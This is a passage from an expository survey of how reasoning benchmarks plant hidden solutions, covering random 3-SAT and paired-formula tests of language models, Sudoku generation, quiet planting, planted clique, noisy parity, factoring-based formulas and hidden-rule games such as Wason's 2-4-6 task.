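Hazra and colleagues attribute the dip to the absence of surface cues. At high densities, for instance, a model can learn that a long list of clauses usually means "unsatisfiable", but this no longer works near the transition. Their data also support the simpler explanation that models guess a plausible assignment. For every model except R1, accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, in both the easy and hard regions, as it would if the models were guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share, which is better evidence that it was searching than its overall score is.

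### Pairs of formulas that differ by one edit

Zhang and colleagues tested larger formulas and found that ordinary accuracy can be almost meaningless on this task. They first drew 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 and tested 12 models on them. Most models scored at or near 100% at a density of 3.5, and most scored close to zero at 5.0 and above. Accuracy fell because the models answered "satisfiable" for nearly every formula, which is almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5.0. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as the density rose, and it fell later and more gradually than the share of formulas that were actually satisfiable.

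The models also had to report how many guesses they had made and how many conflicts they had encountered. These counts showed no consistent peak near the transition, so Zhang and colleagues dismissed them as by-products of the generated text rather than evidence of search depth.

They then built a test on which a fixed answer earns nothing:

1. Draw formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0, where most are satisfiable, and keep only those that MiniSat finds unsatisfiable.
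2. Change the sign of one literal, replace one variable with another, or delete one clause, until MiniSat finds a solution.
3. Ask the model about both formulas, and count the pair as solved only if both answers are correct.

There are 70 pairs for each number of variables. The two formulas in a pair are almost identical, so a model can't use length or density to tell which one is satisfiable. The share of pairs solved, called the Accurate Differentiation Rate, can never exceed ordinary accuracy and may be far lower. If a model is right on all the satisfiable formulas and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its accuracy is 80% but it solves only 60% of the pairs. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and solves no pairs, while random guessing would solve a quarter of them on average.

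With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%. Models without extended reasoning typically solved fewer than 20% of the pairs, which is worse than random guessing would do, because they tended to give both formulas the same answer. GPT-5 solved 79% of the pairs with 25 variables. It solved 35% with 50 variables, but only about 20% of those runs finished before the time limit, so this figure is a poor measure of what the model could do with more time.

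On 2-SAT, where each clause has two literals and fast methods exist, GPT-5 still scored well with up to 50 variables, so long lists of clauses alone don't explain its failures on 3-SAT. But when Zhang and colleagues translated the 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover, an equivalent problem about networks, GPT-5's score at 25 variables dropped from 79% to about 27%. The translation doesn't change any of the answers, so a score on 3-SAT may not carry over even to the same problem in another form.

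The pairs are also biased, because unsatisfiable formulas at such low densities become rarer, and so less typical, as n grows. Their satisfiable partners are probably untypical too, since one edit would leave them with no solution and they are likely to have fewer solutions than most formulas at that density. The scores therefore measure how well a model tells apart formulas that differ by one edit, and they would probably be higher on satisfiable formulas drawn at random.

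### Newer models, and models that can use tools

OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-5, but few results have been published for newer models on random 3-SAT. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including satisfiability. They report that accuracy across the nine fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain level of complexity. They measure the complexity of satisfiability puzzles by clause density, which is awkward because extra clauses past the transition make a formula easier for a solver.

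All these results concern models working in text alone. A model that can run programs can pass the formula to MiniSat instead of searching for a solution itself. Similarly, in 2024 Hazra and colleagues had the model translate the menu puzzle into a solver's input format and let the solver do the rest, and they report a considerable improvement. With a solver, 3-SAT mostly tests whether the model can translate the problem correctly, and formulas with 50 variables are no longer a challenge.

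Code helps less if no ready-made solver exists. *PuzzlePlex* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 15 puzzles with no published strategy. On the easier single-player puzzles without chance elements, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.64 out of 1 when it chose the moves itself, while the programs it wrote averaged 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 directly and its programs averaged 0.34, although the best of the 32 reached 0.68. The direct scores have very wide margins of error, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so the comparison may look different today. A score on any of these puzzles is hard to interpret unless the examiner reports whether the model could run code.

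### Grid puzzles with exactly one solution

Sudoku and similar pencil puzzles avoid the problem of lopsided labels because every puzzle has a solution and the task is to produce it in full. The solution is also unique, so a verifier can compare grids. To guarantee uniqueness, a designer uses a complete solver to find one solution, adds a constraint that excludes it, and runs the solver again. If the second run finds no solution, the first is unique.

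Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *ClassicLogic*, combine this check with a control on difficulty for Sudoku and three related number puzzles. Their generator starts from a finished grid, in which every cell is a clue, and visits the clues in random order. It removes a clue only if two conditions hold:

1. A complete solver confirms that the puzzle still has exactly one solution.
2. A restricted solver, which knows only the strategies allowed at the chosen level, can still reach that solution.

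A single pass is enough for uniqueness. Removing clues can only add solutions, so a clue that the puzzle needed earlier remains necessary later.

The restricted solver uses strategies that human players have named. In a naked pair, two cells in a row can hold only the same two digits, such as 2 and 8, so the player can rule those digits out for the rest of the row. In an X-wing, a digit has only two possible places in each of two rows, and those places lie in the same two columns. The digit must then fill one place in each column, so the player can rule it out elsewhere in those columns. A swordfish applies the same reasoning to three rows and three columns. Shahid and Rothe grade a strategy by how many layers of simpler ones it builds on.

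The second condition sets only an upper limit on difficulty. A puzzle solvable with advanced strategies may also be solvable with simple ones, so a designer who wants a hard puzzle must confirm that the simpler strategies fail. Shahid and Rothe record the smallest set of strategies that each puzzle layout requires. Because clue removal is slow, they do it in advance and make new puzzles from the stored layouts by rotating or reflecting the grid and exchanging digits. These variants look different but require the same reasoning, so a thousand variants of one layout provide much less information about a solver than a thousand separate layouts.

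To check the grades, they generated 33 Sudokus at each of three levels and ran an independent solver that did not use the named strategies. It averaged 2.1 milliseconds on easy puzzles, 15.8 on moderate ones and 75.6 on hard ones. They also report a rank correlation of 0.98 between level and solving time, but with three groups of 33 the correlation cannot exceed about 0.94 unless many times are identical, so the averages are safer evidence.

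Such puzzles remain difficult for language models in text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 grid puzzles from Simon Tatham's collection. The model solved 83.8% at the trivial level, 69.5% at the level easy for people, 58.1% at the normal level and 5.7% at the hard level. Three open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, solved at most 1% of the hard puzzles.

Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, used a solver to confirm that 62,231 puzzles designed by people each had a unique solution. He tested 51 models on 300 of them, covering 20 types. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% in a single attempt, although 35% of its requests failed before it returned an answer. It solved at most 5 of the 15 Sudokus. On a smaller set of 84 puzzles, it solved 20.2% in a single attempt and 56.0% when it could place moves one at a time and use a program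 that identified broken rules but didn't suggest moves. Part of the difficulty in the single attempt was therefore keeping a long solution free of errors.

Waugh also looked for what made a puzzle hard for the models. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in how often they solved a puzzle, and the type of puzzle explained about 24%. The best single predictor he found was how much a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves, which explained about 39%. Models did better on puzzles whose solutions had repetitive moves, which neither grid size nor a list of named strategies measures directly.

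## Hiding solutions where no efficient method is known to find them

Planting a solution guarantees that a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. The alternative is to draw random formulas and keep the satisfiable ones, but solvers are too slow to identify them when the formulas have thousands of variables and are near the phase transition. Planting also changes the formula in ways that can lead a solver to the solution, and much of the research on planting is about removing these traces.

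### How naive planting leaks

The generator in the worked example discards the one sign pattern, out of eight for each clause, in which the secret assignment makes all three literals false. A literal agrees with the secret assignment if the assignment makes it true. Of the seven remaining patterns, three have one agreeing literal, three have two, and one has three, so 12 of the 21 literals agree. A literal therefore agrees 4/7 of the time (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005, *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*). In the six clauses of the worked example, 10 of the 18 literals agree.

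A solver can exploit this with a majority vote, setting each variable to true if it appears more often without "not" than with it. In the worked example, the vote gets B and C right and ties on A and D. In a large formula at a density of 4.27, each variable appears about 12.8 times, and the appearances that agree with the planted solution outnumber the others by 12.8/7, or about 1.8, on average. This difference has a standard deviation of √12.8, or about 3.6, so the vote is right for roughly 70% of the variables. At a density of 20, it would be right for about 87%. With enough clauses, the vote finds the whole assignment, and *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes only linear time.

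The clauses' bias towards the secret values also helps solvers that don't count votes. WalkSAT, a local search method, starts from a random assignment and flips variables one at a time to repair broken clauses. Because of the bias, these flips tend to move the assignment towards the planted solution.

### Balancing the literals

An early fix was to hide two opposite solutions. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore rejected every clause that violated either the secret assignment or its complement, in which every variable has the opposite value. The remaining clauses have one or two literals that agree with the secret assignment, equally often, so the votes split evenly. They found these formulas about as hard as ordinary random ones for all four solvers they tried. But a year later, Jia and colleagues reported that WalkSAT solves them in polynomial time. Once a few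 variables happen to match one of the two hidden assignments, the clauses make neighbouring variables more likely to match it too.

Jia and colleagues instead hid a single assignment and made a clause rarer the more of its literals agreed with that assignment. A clause with t agreeing literals has weight qᵗ, where q is a number between 0 and 1, and clauses with no agreeing literals remain forbidden. Setting q = 1 gives naive planting.

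To find the value of q that balances the votes, take one literal in a clause and add up the weights of the patterns in which it agrees and those in which it doesn't. The other two literals contribute 1 if neither agrees, 2q for the two patterns in which one agrees, and q² if both do, for a total of (1 + q)². If the chosen literal agrees, the total weight is q(1 + q)². If it disagrees, the total is (1 + q)² − 1, because the pattern with no agreeing literal is forbidden. The literal agrees half the time when these are equal:

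q(1 + q)² = (1 + q)² − 1.

Multiplying out and dividing by q gives q² + q = 1, so q is about 0.618. With this value of q, about 57% of clauses have one agreeing literal, 35% have two and 7% have three. Under naive planting, the shares are 43%, 43% and 14%.

The balanced formulas were much harder for solvers. Jia and colleagues ran survey propagation, a method from statistical physics that passes estimates of their states between clauses and variables, on formulas with 10,000 variables. It solved naively planted formulas up to a density of 5.6 and formulas with two opposite solutions up to about 4.8. On the balanced formulas it failed at 4.25, the same density as on random formulas with nothing planted. At a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables on the balanced formulas, but only polynomially on the two earlier kinds.

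Lowering q further makes the majority point away from the secret assignment. At q = 0.5, only 47% of literals agree with it. Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive. At q = 0.4, WalkSAT typically failed to solve formulas with just 200 variables at densities above 5, even with up to 100 million steps. These formulas are hard only if they have enough clauses, because at lower densities they also have solutions in the direction the majority points, which solvers find easily. A solver designed with knowledge of the generator could also avoid being misled by setting each variable against the majority of its literals.

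### Quiet planting and distribution complexity

Even when single literals are balanced, a method that compares pairs of literals can still detect the planting. Two literals in the same clause both agree or both disagree with the planted solution only 38% of the time in the balanced formulas, compared with half the time in a random clause.

Quiet planting aims to remove such traces. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) describes it as planting that changes the properties of random instances as little as possible. Ideally, the planted solution looks like one picked at random from the solutions of an ordinary instance. Zdeborová and Krzakala study problems in which changing a single variable always breaks a satisfied constraint, such as the requirement that exactly one variable in each group of three be true. Partly by proof and partly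 by physical argument, they predict that planted instances go from easy to hard and back to easy as constraints are added. In part of the hard region, the planted solution is almost always the only one. When the density of constraints is high, a message-passing method converges directly to the planted solution.

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2015), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure how quiet a planting is by its distribution complexity, r, the number of literals in a clause that a solver must consider together to see any statistical sign of the secret assignment. If literals that agree with the assignment are written as −1 and those that disagree as +1, r is the size of the smallest set of positions in the clause where the product of the values has a nonzero average. Naive planting has r = 1 because individual literals already tend to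 agree with the secret assignment, while the balanced formulas have r = 2.

A designer can reach r = 3 in 3-SAT by giving three quarters of the clauses one agreeing literal and the other quarter three. Any two literals in a clause then both agree or both disagree exactly half the time, as in a random clause. But every clause now has an odd number of agreeing literals, so it is equivalent to a linear equation about the secret values. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding and subtracting equations, solves the whole system quickly. Feldman and colleagues note that with longer clauses of k literals, a designer can reach r = k − 1 without such linear constraints.

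The value of r largely determines how many clauses a solver needs. With n variables, the planted assignment becomes the only solution after roughly n log n clauses, but the best general methods known need about n^(r/2) clauses to find it. With 1,000 variables and r = 4, the solution is unique after about 7,000 clauses, while known fast methods need about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For r = 2, n^(r/2) is n, so there is no wide gap. The balanced 3-SAT formulas can be hard only over a limited range of densities, and a designer who wants a large gap needs longer clauses.

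Feldman and colleagues proved that a gap exists for statistical query algorithms, which use estimates of averages over the clauses, such as the share that contain both A and "not B", and never see an individual clause. If each query has a yes-or-no answer for any given clause, these algorithms need about nʳ clauses. If queries can have many possible answers, they need only about n^(r/2), which matches the best general methods that read the clauses directly. Many standard techniques have statistical query versions, including gradient descent, convex optimization and simulated annealing. Gaussian elimination does not, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

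Ahmadi and colleagues extended quiet planting to several solutions at chosen distances from one another, because heuristics might exploit solutions that are all nearly alike. Gaussian elimination solves their formulas too, unless the designer adds noise. Noise complicates checking the answer. If a designer draws 8% of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula without regard to the planted assignment, that assignment violates about 1% of all clauses. The verifier must then accept an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses, and another assignment may satisfy more of them than the planted one does.

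### Planted clique

In the planted clique problem, the designer takes n points and links each pair with probability 1/2, then picks k points at random and links them all to one another. The solver sees the finished network and must find the k points.

Random networks contain cliques even when none is planted. According to Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, the largest has about 2 log₂ n points, which is 27 when n is 10,000. A larger planted clique can be identified in principle because it is the biggest in the network. Exhaustive search is impractical, since a search that started from groups of 13 points would have about 10⁴² groups to check. Known fast methods work only when the planted clique has on the order of √n points or more, and √n here is 100.

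A solver that looks for points with unusually many links shows why √n matters. In a network of 10,000 points, each has about 5,000 links, with a standard deviation of 50. Membership in a planted clique of 100 adds about 50 links, so roughly 1,600 ordinary points have at least as many links as a typical member. Spectral methods do better by combining evidence from the whole network. They represent it as a table with +1 for each link and −1 for each missing link, then compute the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest overall pattern. This value is on the order of √n for a random table, while a clique of k points guarantees at least k − 1.

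The figure of 100 is a rough guide, because √n comes with a constant that depends on the method. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that an earlier message-passing method works down to about 0.61√n and their own to 0.332√n, which are 61 and 33 for 10,000 points. Slower polynomial-time methods can reach smaller multiples of √n. These results are consistent with the conjecture that fast methods fail when k grows more slowly than √n. But at 10,000 points the hard region between 27 and 33 is so narrow that it may not exist, while at a million points it runs from 40 to 332.

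These formulas describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they can be inaccurate for a particular n. For 10,000 points, a direct calculation gives an average of about 12 naturally occurring cliques of 21 points, but only 0.003 of 22 points. The largest natural clique therefore almost never exceeds 21 points, well below the 27 that the formula gives. *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to quiet planting. Its guarantees about hardness and the number of solutions apply to typical instances with very many variables, which makes quiet planting less useful for small and medium-sized tests.

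Planting a clique also slightly increases the total number of links. A clique of 27 points adds about 176 links on average to a network of some 25 million, but the standard deviation of that total is about 3,500. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) proves that if the planted clique conjecture is true and k is well below √n, no fast method can tell such a network from one with nothing planted noticeably better than counting links does. The paper also constructs another way of planting cliques that removes even this increase, so that a fast method's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

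### Evidence for the gap

Nobody has proved that fast methods must fail for cliques much smaller than √n, even assuming that P and NP differ. The evidence for this conjecture is decades of failed attempts to find a fast method and proofs that particular families of methods fail.

One family consists of low-degree polynomials, which add up products of a limited number of entries in the data. Counting triangles in a network takes a polynomial of degree three, because each triangle is a product of three links. Wein reports that such polynomials fail, in a precise sense, when k is far below √n, and that they capture most of the best algorithms known for problems of this type. Statistical query algorithms also fail, as does the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a series of increasingly computationally demanding optimization problems that replace the yes-or-no choice of each point with something easier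 to compute. Kunisky and Mao note that the proofs for sum-of-squares do not cover a narrow range just below √n.

Researchers have also shown that a fast method for any of several other problems, such as finding hidden communities in networks, would yield a fast method for planted clique or a variant of it. The many people who have worked on those problems have therefore indirectly tested the conjecture.

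However, the three families do not provide three independent confirmations. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that all three fail to learn a parity from noiseless examples, which Gaussian elimination does easily. They also found an exception that does not involve linear equations over bits. Random points in d dimensions lie exactly on two parallel planes, and the solver must find the direction in which the planes are separated. The best earlier fast methods needed more than about d² points, and the bounds for low-degree polynomials suggested that this was unavoidable. Zadik and colleagues solved the problem with d + 1 points, using a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points. In 100 dimensions, this means 101 points instead of about 10,000.

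Their method works only because the points lie exactly on the planes, and a little noise makes it fail. A noisy version of a closely related problem is provably hard if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. This suggests that designers should add noise when they rely on these predictions, although it isn't always clear what counts as noise. Zadik and colleagues discuss whether planted clique should count as a noiseless problem.

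Feldman and colleagues once conjectured that their lower bounds held for every efficient algorithm, after excluding a class of problems that they thought covered everything Gaussian elimination could solve. Applebaum and Lovett disproved this with an algorithm that fixes some variables before applying elimination. The revised conjecture requires noise in the clauses. Wein regards low-degree bounds as a principled way to predict where fast methods fail, but warns against too much confidence in them.

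### Learning parities with and without noise

Parity learning is the simplest example of a problem that noise makes hard. The designer picks a secret set of positions in a string of n bits, and the solver must find the set from labeled examples. Each example is a random n-bit string, labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in the secret positions and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the strings have three bits and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for secret positions and 0 for the others. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples give

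s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are the first and the third. Gaussian elimination recovers long secret strings the same way and needs only slightly more than n examples.

The task is much harder for a method that relies on averages. If the secret set has ten positions, the label looks random from any nine of them alone, so there is no partial progress to build on. A 100-bit string has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten positions, and each average can provide useful information about only a small share of them.

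This makes parity a good test of what a learning system can do beyond averaging. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights using averages over batches of examples, and Feldman and colleagues count gradient-based methods among those with statistical query versions. Their bounds suggest that a network trained this way can learn small secret sets with enough training but will fail on large ones, even on noiseless data, where elimination would solve the problem at once. A language model that reads the examples in its prompt can carry out elimination step by step in text, or write a program that does. Success then shows that the model recognised the problem and applied a known method correctly.

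Elimination fails when the labels are noisy, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, a sum of m equations has the right label only when an even number of the originals were wrong, which happens with probability (1 + 0.8ᵐ)/2. This is 82% for two equations but less than 51% for 20, barely better than a guess. Long strings require sums of many equations, so the result is almost useless. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for the noisy problem when the secret can be any set of positions.

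Mandrà and colleagues built test instances from the encryption scheme that Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, which is closely related to noisy parity. The scheme uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. The designer chooses a code with a fast repair method, scrambles the code, encodes a secret message with the scrambled version, and flips a fixed number of bits. A solver must recover the message from what is in effect a set of linear equations, some of which are wrong. The designer can undo the scrambling and repair the errors quickly. Each instance has exactly one best answer, and the size of the code controls the difficulty.

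If an AI system beats the conjectured limit on one of these tasks, for instance by recovering large secret sets from noisy labels, the most likely explanation is a leak in the generator. For example, if the same string appears many times with independently drawn noise, a majority vote recovers its true label and elimination works again. A designer can look for such leaks in the code and run simple statistical methods on the instances. The system may also have succeeded because the instances were small, as would a method that finds cliques of 33 among 10,000 points. To test this, the designer can increase n and check whether the system still succeeds as the predicted gap widens. If neither explanation holds, the system may have found a new algorithm. The lattice method shows that this can happen, but for noisy parity or planted clique it would be a major discovery. The designer should then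 ask for the method and test it separately.

### Instances built from factoring

Multiplying two large primes gives a planted factoring problem whose difficulty a designer can control through the primes' length in bits. In *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, Hen (2026) turns such products into satisfiability formulas. The variables represent the unknown bits of the two primes and the intermediate steps of binary long multiplication, including the carries. The clauses require every step to be correct and the result to equal the known product. Any satisfying assignment therefore contains a valid factorization, which the verifier can check by multiplying.

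The number of clauses grows quickly because each column of the multiplication sends carries to the next. For two primes of d bits, it grows roughly as d⁴. According to Hen's formulas, two 27-bit primes produce about 1.7 million clauses before simplification.

Hen tested two modern SAT solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, on primes of 8 to 27 bits. The median running time of each roughly doubled with each additional bit, reaching about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) at 27 bits. If the doubling continued, 35-bit primes would take about a month. This steady growth makes the formulas convenient for comparing SAT solvers.

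The same instances are easy for a program written to treat them as factoring problems. A 27-bit prime is smaller than 135 million, so the program can read the product from the formula and divide it by every odd number up to that size in about a second. At 35 bits this would take about four minutes. At these sizes, the difficulty comes from expressing the problem as a formula rather than from factoring. An AI system that can run code may therefore solve an instance that a SAT solver fails to solve, by recognising the multiplication and factoring the product.

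Much larger primes make factoring itself hard for every method known on ordinary computers, but only if the designer chooses them carefully. If the two primes are close together, their product is slightly less than a perfect square, and a solver can find them by searching near the product's square root. For example, 10,403 is 102² − 1, which is 101 × 103. For tests of unconventional hardware, Mandrà and colleagues mention that optimization devices would need exponentially fine precision to represent the problem in its usual form, and that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor the product with Shor's algorithm.

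## Games in which the player must find a hidden rule

In most hidden-rule games, the player chooses which examples to learn the rule from, whereas in parity learning the generator draws them at random. The designer plants a rule, the player proposes things to test, and a person or program answers yes or no to whether each one fits, until the player can state the rule. These games therefore test whether a player asks useful questions as well as whether it draws the right conclusion from the answers.

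### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known game of this kind. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

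Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, usually a narrower one such as "increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, 15 had tested only triples that matched their own reasons. Students whose first rule was wrong had tested an average of 3.7 triples before announcing it, against 8 for those who were right. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

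Many psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were following a habit that often works. They call a test positive if the player's hypothesis predicts a "yes" and negative if it predicts a "no". Which kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for a player who believes the rule is "increasing by two".

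| True rule | The hypothesis is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | none exists | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" | none exists |

Wason's task is the case in the top row. The player's hypothesis is that the numbers increase by two, but the hidden rule is only that they increase, so a player who makes only positive tests always gets a "yes". Negative tests don't always help either, since the triple 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", as the hypothesis predicts.

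Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which a small change of wording made people much more likely to find the rule. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenter labelled triples "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and made positive tests of both, and a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

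### How much a yes-or-no answer can reveal

Suppose a generator picks one of 1,024 equally likely rules. After k yes-or-no answers, the player has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and can announce only one rule for each sequence. Identifying every rule with certainty therefore takes at least ten answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Seven answers allow at most 128 sequences, so no player can be right more than 12.5% of the time. Ten answers are enough only if every test splits the remaining rules in half, which a game may not allow.

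Most tests reveal less than this. If p is the probability the player should give to a "yes", the expected information from the answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when p is 1/2, about 0.47 when p is 9/10, and 0 when the answer is certain. The formula assumes that a rule always gives the same answer to the same test. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) gives a more general version that measures how much the player's beliefs are expected to change. It covers rules that hold only most of the time.

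Suppose a player of the 2-4-6 game considers four rules equally likely: "increasing", "increasing in equal steps", "increasing by two" and "consecutive even numbers". Two well-chosen tests are enough to tell them apart. The triple 5, 10, 15 fits only the first two rules, so testing it gives one bit of information. If the answer is "yes", testing 1, 2, 7 decides between "increasing" and "increasing in equal steps". If it is "no", testing 3, 5, 7 decides between the other two. Triples that fit all four rules, such as 8, 10, 12, reveal nothing, however many the player tests.

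### Why examples alone never settle the rule

This calculation needs a list of possible rules, and the examples don't supply one. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Wason's task with triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100. There are eight million of these triples, and any set of them could in principle be the rule. "Increasing, except for 17, 40, 92" fits the same answers as "increasing" until someone tests that triple.

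Designers therefore restrict the rules. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) presents ZendoWorld, a computer version of the board game Zendo, in which players find rules about scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. Its rules come from a small formal language for counting pieces, comparing numbers of pieces and describing relations such as touching or stacking. Another option is to treat shorter rules as more likely. The inference program in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* gives each rule a starting probability inversely proportional to its length in words.

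The designer must also choose an opening example that does not reveal the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues wrote rules in sets of four and chose starting triples that fit all four. The triple 79, 43, 31, for example, fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Each of the four is the correct rule in a different game, so even a player who knew the set could guess correctly only a quarter of the time before testing anything.

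Designers can also check in advance that a game gives players enough evidence to find the rule. For *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) listed wrong rules that a player might plausibly infer, then built levels so that each wrong rule fails on at least one level. A language model then played the finished game without being told the rule, to test whether the rule could be found. The researchers rejected five of 42 candidate rules, most often because models could not learn them.

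### Deciding whether a stated rule is correct

Players state rules in their own words, so the verifier must recognise the planted rule even when it is worded differently. Klayman and Ha treat two rules as identical if they pick out the same set of things. With only eight million possible triples, a program can check this directly by running both rules, once they are in code, on every triple. Jhaveri and colleagues translated the players' rules into Python to check whether each test fitted the current guess, but they used a language model to judge whether the final rule was correct.

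ZendoWorld has about 10¹⁸ possible scenes, too many to compare the player's guess with the hidden rule on every one. Testing random scenes would catch large differences between the two rules but miss small ones. If they disagree on one scene in a million, 1,000 random scenes have about a 0.1% chance of including one where they disagree. The environment instead rewrites both rules in a standard form and compares the text. A language model first translates any guess made in English, and if the translation fails, another language model decides whether the rules match. Two equivalent rules could still have different standard forms, in which case the player would lose despite guessing correctly.

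Success rates also depend on how many attempts are counted. In Wason's study, six out of 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and according to Jhaveri and colleagues, 21 of the students eventually found it. In Jhaveri and colleagues' own version, the model announces a rule on each of up to 45 turns, and the game counts as solved if any announcement is correct, so its success rates are not comparable with Wason's six out of 29.

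### Do language models test their guesses?

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers because models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule is a broad category from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. The three starting items come from a narrower category within that broad one. For example, if the rule is "animal", the player may see three vertebrates. The player's first guess is therefore usually too narrow, as in Wason's task, and only a negative test can show that.

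Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games (75%), and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Models that made more positive tests won less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of the tests made by each model without extended reasoning.

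With only 12 models, such a correlation could simply mean that stronger models are better at everything. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the 1,200 individual games while allowing for differences between models, and a higher share of positive tests still strongly predicted failure. But the starting items suggest too narrow a rule, which makes negative tests necessary. If they suggested too broad a rule, positive tests would be the useful ones, as Klayman and Ha showed. The result is therefore good evidence about how models handle guesses that are too narrow, but weak evidence that negative testing is a better habit in general.

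In these games, a second copy of the model judged whether the proposed items fitted the rule, so the answers did not come from the planted truth. A person checked a sample of these judgments against WordNet. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the person and the model ranged from 0.34, for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts on final guesses, to 0.98, for GPT-5.2-Chat. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of wrong answers on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game. They must therefore have missed many errors, which would tend to hide an effect. A designer who already has the correct answers in a database should use them to run the game wherever possible.

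The small set of rules is also a weakness. The hidden rule in each of the 100 games is one of five categories: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. A model that had seen the published games could name the right category from the starting items without testing anything.

When models lost, they often drifted to guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. But lost games run the full 20 turns, which gives a model more chances to make such a guess, so the drift may be partly a result of losing.

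Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether advice that helps people also helps models. They ran 11 model configurations on 80 games each. One prompt asked the model to construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and another used the DAX and MED labels. The success rate rose from 42% without advice to an average of 56% over the two prompts, but these figures match only the six configurations that reason at length before answering. For the other five, the averages in the results table are 19% without advice, 25% with the first prompt and 13% with the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 73% without advice and 78% with either prompt.

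Louapre's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (2026) uses Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule about which cards are allowed. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, the paper links LLMs' strategies to human-like traits that affect how well they play.

### Does longer reasoning hurt?

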